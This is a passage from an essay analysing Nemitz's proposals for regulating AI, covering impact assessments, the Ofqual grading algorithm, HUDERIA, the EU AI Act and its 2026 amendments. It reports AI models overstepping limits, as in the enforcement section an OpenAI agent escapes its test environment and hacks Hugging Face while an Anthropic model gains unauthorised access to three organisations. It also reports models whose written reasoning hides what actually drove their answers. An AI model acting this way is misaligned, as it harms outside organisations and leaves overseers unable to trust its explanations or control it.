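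Nemitz suggests three ways to develop general principles for AI. The simplest is to make any action illegal for AI if it would be illegal for a person, regardless of intent or negligence. A landlord whose software rejects tenants because of their ethnicity could then not avoid liability by saying that nobody intended it.

This rule would be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. Intent often separates a crime from a mistake, since a false statement about a product is fraud only if the seller means to deceive. The rule would miss harms that come from scale. A police officer may recognise a face in a crowd, but a camera network that recognises every face can do harm that one officer cannot. The rule would not even produce the law Nemitz wants on machines in political debate, because a person who argues about politics online does nothing illegal.

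Another option is to borrow from the regulation of medicines, where companies must test a product, obtain approval before selling it and monitor its effects for as long as people use it. Such monitoring suits AI well, because many faults appear only in use. Approval is harder to transfer, because a drug has a fixed composition and approved uses, while developers keep updating AI models and customers keep finding new uses for them. An authority would have to decide which changes need a fresh approval.

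The remaining route is technology assessment, in which experts study a technology's likely effects and report to parliament. European parliaments have done this for decades and share their studies in a common database. The US equivalent, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995, during Bill Clinton's presidency, after a new Republican majority in Congress cut its funding. Nemitz mistakenly writes that it closed under Ronald Reagan. The correct history is more awkward for him, because Congress got rid of its own independent advisers, and parliamentary assessment works only if parliament wants to be informed.

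### Three levels of impact assessment

Nemitz would make technology assessment compulsory at three levels: for parliaments, for developers and users of AI, and for each affected individual. He specifies the second level in far more detail than the other two.

| | Parliament | Developers and users | Affected individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Experts assess the technology; governments and legislators decide what to do | The company or authority that develops or uses the AI | The person asks for an explanation |
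| When | Ideally before anyone deploys a high-risk technology | At the latest before release or sale | Nemitz sets no time |
| What becomes public | Nemitz does not say | The assessment, if the AI will serve public authorities or the wider public | Nothing; the explanation goes to the person |
| Who checks | Nemitz names nobody | Public authorities | Nemitz names nobody |
| Sanction | None, though a new law may follow | Penalties strong enough to deter | Nemitz does not say |

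The model for the middle level is the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, which organisations must carry out before they process personal data in especially risky ways. Nemitz would extend the assessment to all effects on democracy, the rule of law and human rights, whether or not the AI uses personal data. It would apply at least to AI that could be used in exercising public power, in politics or in services of general use. A public authority using high-risk AI would also have to make its own assessment, rather than rely only on the seller's paperwork, and present a plan for reducing the risks.

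General-purpose AI models complicate this, because one model could serve all these areas. The developer could assess the model's general weaknesses, but a benefits office would still have to assess what happens when it uses the model on claimants.

At the individual level, anyone affected by the use of AI would have a right to be told, on request, how the AI works, what logic it follows and how its use affects their interests. The GDPR already gives people a similar right for some automated decisions that use their personal data.

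### The A-level algorithm

In 2020, the pandemic led the British government to cancel school exams, including A-levels, which largely decide who gets into which university. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, asked teachers to propose a grade for each student and to rank the students in each subject. Its statistical model then predicted a spread of grades for each school, based mainly on the school's results in previous years, and assigned those grades to students according to the teachers' ranking. When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days later the government gave them their teachers' proposed grades wherever these were higher.

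In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Used According to the Law* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Nemitz and Eike Gräf note that the protesting students blamed the government that had chosen the tool, and argue that a person or organisation must always answer for what an algorithm does. The case is a good test of the three-level assessment, though they do not apply it. The model was a fairly simple formula that involved no machine learning, so a law with a narrow definition of AI would not have covered it.

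A parliamentary assessment could have exposed the basic policy choice. The education secretary had instructed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. This limited grade inflation but disadvantaged strong students in schools with weak results. Parliament never voted on that trade-off. Members of parliament saw the danger but lacked the power to act on it. A House of Commons committee urged Ofqual in July to publish its model immediately, but Ofqual released the full details only on results day. However, anyone doing such an assessment years earlier would probably not have foreseen a pandemic.

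The middle level would probably have caught the most. Ofqual had tested its model, checked it for bias and found no systematic disadvantage for groups protected by equality law. But the model could not handle very small classes, so students in groups of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades. Such groups were more common in private schools, where the share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points in comprehensive schools. Outside statisticians could have spotted this in a published assessment. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts in April but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. Nemitz's demand for publication matters more here than his demand for an assessment, because Ofqual had already done one.

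An individual explanation would have helped least. Ofqual could truthfully have told a student that her teachers ranked her fourth and that only three students at her school usually got an A. She would have understood the decision but still had no way to show that her own work deserved a better grade. Ofqual also maintained that its process was not fully automated because teachers and exam boards took part. On that view, the GDPR's strictest rules would not have applied. Nemitz's broader right to an explanation would have applied anyway, but the student also needed a right to have her grade reconsidered.

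Nemitz and Gräf also ask whether a task should be automated at all, a question the 2018 scheme does not address directly. In this case, the alternative also had serious drawbacks. After the government switched to teachers' grades, the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. A useful assessment would have compared the algorithm with that result rather than with a normal exam year.

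### Turning principles into requirements

Nemitz argues that laws, unlike code, need people to apply them. This seems to conflict with asking programmers to build the rule of law into software, since no line of code can make a system proportionate.

*Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, by the German legal scholar Günther (2026), discusses the "microdirective", an instruction that AI calculates for one person in one situation. For example, a driver with twelve years' experience might get a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Günther warns that citizens who each receive a private rule cannot compare their treatment or object together. People who only follow instructions may also lose the habit of judging whether a rule is right. He thinks the acceptability of technical enforcement depends on how widely it is used, and he sees little reason to object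 to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car.

"By design" therefore makes most sense if it means building systems so that people can apply the law to them. Developers can make a system record its decisions, tell people that it has assessed them, and give an official the time and power to overrule it. Engineers can specify these features and auditors can test them, but legislators and judges would still decide whether the system's purpose is fair. This resolves the conflict but makes the idea more modest than the slogan, because a system with all these features could still carry out an unjust policy.

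The clearest design requirement for democracy comes from the Verfassungsblog article, in which Nemitz and Gräf argue that a newly elected majority must be able to change what an automated system does, at a reasonable cost and speed. A city that cannot afford to reprogram its traffic system has in effect let an earlier council bind a later one. A public authority could set a maximum price and a deadline for such changes in its contract with the supplier. They also describe a German rule that public bodies usually need a specific legal basis for automation and may not automate decisions that require discretion. Under that rule, software can calculate a tax bill, but an official must decide whether hardship justifies an exception.

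### Giving reasons

Nemitz's strictest condition is that public authorities cannot use AI if neither the program nor a human can explain its decisions, because authorities have a duty to give reasons for what they decide. He rejects technology companies' claim that such explanations are impossible and points to research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. But the fact that this research is under way does not show that the problem has been solved.

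Language models can write a convincing explanation for almost anything, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer, which makes the condition harder to meet than it looks. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Another Anthropic team traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough total and worked out the last digit separately, but when the researchers asked for its method, it described carrying the one.

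These tests show that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of what produced a decision. A model could reject an applicant because of her foreign-sounding name and then write a letter citing her income as the reason. The tests were artificial and used older models, so the percentages do not measure how often a newer model would mislead a benefits office.

Officials can hide their real motives too, sometimes from themselves. The law deals with this by requiring stated reasons that justify the decision and that a court can review. An official who checks a model's draft against the file and takes responsibility for it could meet that standard. An auditor can also test software in a way that nobody can test an official, by submitting the same application under a different name and seeing whether the result changes.

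The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 credit-scoring case. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. Telling them how different data would have changed the result may be enough. Nemitz's condition is workable if it requires reasons that outsiders can check in this way, but it would rule out most advanced AI if it requires a full account of a model's inner workings.

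### HUDERIA and the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has come closest to putting Nemitz's assessment into practice. It began, as he recommends, by examining existing law. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, summarise the Council's 2020 feasibility study, which concluded that current rules did not adequately protect democracy, the rule of law and human rights from the risks of AI.

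The Council of Europe then set out a method for assessing AI systems in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). A team first studies the system and its context. It can then consult the people whom the system may affect, assess the possible harms in detail and plan how to prevent or repair them. The team repeats the review as the system or its context changes, and it can skip the later steps for systems that pose little risk.

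HUDERIA also includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the data are good enough. Nemitz and Gräf wanted authorities to ask these questions, and both would have applied to Ofqual's model.

For each possible harm, the team considers how serious it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is. This works reasonably well for a wrongly refused benefit, but harm to democracy is much harder to assess. The Council of Europe lists risks such as disinformation, manipulation and the use of algorithms to screen political candidates, and suggests considering widespread and lasting effects on institutions. However, it sets no threshold and no formula for combining the factors, so two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the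 same social media feed.

A single developer also cannot see the combined effect of many companies' systems on public debate. Under HUDERIA, teams should consider these effects, but it cannot supply the data. It would be more practical to measure things democracy depends on, such as whether voters know when they are talking to a machine and whether independent researchers can study a platform.

HUDERIA lacks the enforcement that Nemitz considers essential. It is voluntary, and no authority checks the results or punishes anyone for ignoring it. It was also incomplete when the Council of Europe published it in April 2026, with guidance on responsibilities and consultation still to come.

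The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on the same three principles. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, and according to the Council of Europe, at least three of them must be its member states. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state and does not count towards those three. Albania became the 21st signatory in June. At the end of that month, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU.

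The convention is also weakest on the power of private companies, which is where Nemitz's argument begins. Governments must apply the convention's rules to their own use of AI, but for companies they may instead choose other measures that serve its purpose.

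## The EU AI Act: what matches the argument and what can be traced to it

The AI Act binds private companies directly, so it is a better test than the Council of Europe's convention of what became of Nemitz's proposals. Several of its provisions resemble proposals he made in 2018. That does not show that he influenced them, because many other people were asking for similar rules.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Among the uses it allows, it places the strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring or policing. Separate rules cover chatbots, AI-generated content and general-purpose AI models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, some of which the EU changed in July 2026.

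### How closely the Act matches the 2018 proposals

The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a marked-up text of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which readers can compare with the proposals.

| Nemitz in 2018 | The amended Act | Gap | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the standard for AI | Article 1 names all three among the things the Act protects | States a purpose but creates no duty of its own | February 2025 |
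| Developers and users assess effects on all three | Article 27: public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance assess effects on fundamental rights | Covers only some users, and does not mention democracy | December 2027 |
| People in political debate know when they face a machine | Article 50: developers make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | No duty on the platform that hosts the debate | August 2026 |
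| Approval before sale and monitoring afterwards, as for medicines | Articles 43 and 72: conformity assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards | Most developers assess themselves | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Anyone affected can get an explanation | Article 86: people can ask what role AI played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were | Only for high-risk systems and decisions with serious effects | In practice, December 2027 |
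| Penalties strong enough to deter | Articles 99 and 101: up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, 3% for most other breaches | Sets only the maximum | August 2025; August 2026 for general-purpose models |

Articles 43, 72 and 86 already apply formally, but they have no effect for now because they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet.

The Act matches Nemitz's argument most closely on fundamental rights. A city that wanted to use software to rank applicants for social housing would first have to state whom the system would affect, what harm it could do them and how they could complain. It would also have to send the results to a supervisory authority and publish a summary. But it would not have to ask whether the council had the power to adopt the rules in the software, the question Nemitz wanted courts to ask.

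The Act matches Nemitz's argument much less closely on democracy. It classes AI designed to influence votes as high-risk, but a private consultancy like Cambridge Analytica could use such a system in a campaign without an Article 27 assessment. The Act comes closest to requiring an assessment of effects on democracy where it obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which, according to its preamble, include harm to democratic processes.

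The Act also has no counterpart to the parliamentary level of Nemitz's three-level assessment. The Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and report to Parliament, but a technology may already be in wide use by the time it is reviewed.

### Where the provisions came from

The parts of the Act closest to Nemitz's constitutional argument came from Parliament, not from the Commission, where he worked. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the disclosure duty, conformity assessment, monitoring and fines. In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament added the reference to democracy and the rule of law in Article 1, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation. More than a hundred civil society groups had called for a fundamental rights impact assessment in November 2021.

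The Commission's department for digital policy drafted the Act, and press reports describe Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer there, as the lead author. Nemitz, who advised the justice department, did not write the draft. Commission departments comment on each other's drafts, so he may have influenced the text, but those comments are internal.

There is better evidence for influence through Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The federal government set up this panel in 2018, and Nemitz was one of its 16 members. In October 2019 the panel called for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems and proposed a five-level risk pyramid. Harmless systems at the bottom would need no special rules. For systems at higher levels, the panel recommended transparency duties, then approval before use, then continuous supervision, and finally a ban. The European Commission's White Paper on AI, the consultation document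 that preceded the Act, describes this scheme and credits the panel with it.

The White Paper, however, proposed dividing AI into high-risk AI and everything else instead of adopting the pyramid. The Commission turned to a more graded scheme only in its 2021 proposal. The panel clearly contributed to the debate behind the Act, but 15 people besides Nemitz signed its opinion, and his 2018 paper contains no pyramid. The computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had published a similar five-class scheme in January 2019.

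Citations also provide little evidence of influence. Neither the Act nor the White Paper mentions Nemitz's paper, but EU laws rarely cite scholarship. A citation in an official study would show only that the study's author had read the paper. No published document shows that it caused any provision of the Act.

The GDPR is a simpler explanation for much of the resemblance. Nemitz used it as a model in 2018, and it already had similar assessments and information rights, as well as fines based on turnover. The Act's drafters could borrow from it without reading him. Article 27 of the Act even lets organisations refer to the assessment they have made under the GDPR. Since Nemitz was lead Director for the GDPR reform, he probably did more to shape the AI Act through that law than through his paper.

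### A product-safety law

Nemitz wanted courts to test AI as they test a statute. The Commission instead started from EU rules for products such as toys and lifts. Under those rules, a manufacturer shows that a product meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark and can then sell it throughout the EU. The Act's main legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market, and Article 1 mentions that market before fundamental rights.

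This approach gives engineers requirements they can test, and authorities can act without proof that a system has violated someone's rights. But it suits toys better than software used to judge people. A toy that can choke a child is dangerous in any home, whereas the same risk-scoring program may be harmless in one benefits office and do serious harm in another.

Conformity assessment is how a developer shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For systems used in education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections, developers check their own documents and quality management, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Outside bodies mainly examine certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need independent approval. A company therefore needs no independent check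 to sell a system designed to influence how people vote.

Nemitz also relied on developers' own assessments, but he wanted official checks and, in many cases, publication. Under the Act, authorities can demand a developer's documents and order a system off the market, but they do not have to check it before sale. The public usually sees only an entry in an EU database.

### Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice

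Many of the Act's requirements are broad, such as the rule that high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the members of the committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies.

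This is hard to reconcile with the principle of essentiality. How much bias a hiring tool may show is arguably an essential question, but no parliament votes on the standard that sets the limit. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required free access to the toy-safety standards in the case. Free access lets people read the standards without giving them a say in writing them. The Commission can write its own specifications if the bodies responsible for harmonised standards fail to produce them or give too little attention to fundamental rights.

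Developers of general-purpose models can instead follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. It covers transparency and copyright, and safety and security for the most powerful models. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused.

The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so a developer that rejects it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. This makes the Code more than an ethics code in Nemitz's sense, although companies had a more direct role in drafting it than they would in drafting a statute.

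The political scientists Alvaro Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) are more critical. They compared the 2019 ethics guidelines, the Act and the Code, and found a tension between public oversight and the growing role of technology platforms as "co-stewards of regulation". They warn that companies could capture the regulator. Their comparison can show what role the documents give companies, but not how far companies have used that role to weaken the rules.

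### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2026 the lack of standards became a reason to postpone the law. The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. Accounts give different adoption dates, partly because adoption took several steps. Parliament approved the final text, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 16 June. According to the Official Journal, the Council of member governments followed on 29 June, and both institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

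Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the preamble, the rules were delayed mainly because standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. A system already on sale before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. However, developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

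The Commission originally proposed to start the countdown to the rules applying once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the governments replaced this with fixed dates, so late standards would not postpone the rules automatically. But they chose the latest dates in the proposal, and a future legislature could postpone the rules again.

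The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The Omnibus also let the Commission's AI Office inspect companies and impose daily penalties over AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. Most transparency duties applied from 2 August 2026 as planned, but developers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

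### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

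The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that one OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily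 handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Unlike METR, which had to accept Anthropic's redactions, the Commission can fine a developer that withholds information. But the Act may not cover the incidents. It excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests. The Commission could argue that the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that arise from "the development" of those models. The Commission has not announced a fine against any of these developers.

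### Nemitz and other critics in 2026

FEPS published Nemitz's essay *EU digital policy in 2025* in January 2026, six months before the EU adopted the Omnibus. In much of what he writes there about the AI Act, Nemitz reports other people's criticism. He says consumer groups, digital rights organisations and some governments believe that delay is irresponsible and leaves people exposed to harms such as biased hiring software. He also reports critics' complaint that the voluntary codes of 2025 lack independent monitoring and sanctions and amount to ethics washing.

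Some of this criticism is inaccurate. One objection is that the codes leave out fundamental rights impact assessments and conformity assessments, but the Act requires those for high-risk systems, which the Code of Practice does not cover. Another is that the delay gives developers of foundation models a grace period, but the Omnibus did not change their main timetable. The complaint about sanctions was stronger in January, when the Commission could not yet fine model developers.

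Nemitz appears to speak for himself when he says that companies have had enough time to prepare. He calls it "unacceptable" to make democratic law depend on technical standards whose adoption, he says, industry representatives are blocking. This follows from his 2018 view that courts and authorities can apply general rules without exact instructions. The Act partly supports him, since most developers can legally comply without harmonised standards. But he gives no evidence that industry blocked the standards, and he does not discuss the late national authorities, for which governments were responsible.

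The Portuguese legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also dislikes the Omnibus, but for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". Mazzini, who has since left the Commission, also thinks the Act demands too much. The high-risk rules have never applied, so nobody has yet measured what they cost companies or how many people they protect.

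In the same essay, Nemitz asks the EU to spend far more on enforcement and to give the AI Office enough resources. He also wants public procurement rules to require "democracy impact assessments and democracy by design" for any AI system in public services. Presumably he thinks the AI Act does not already provide these.
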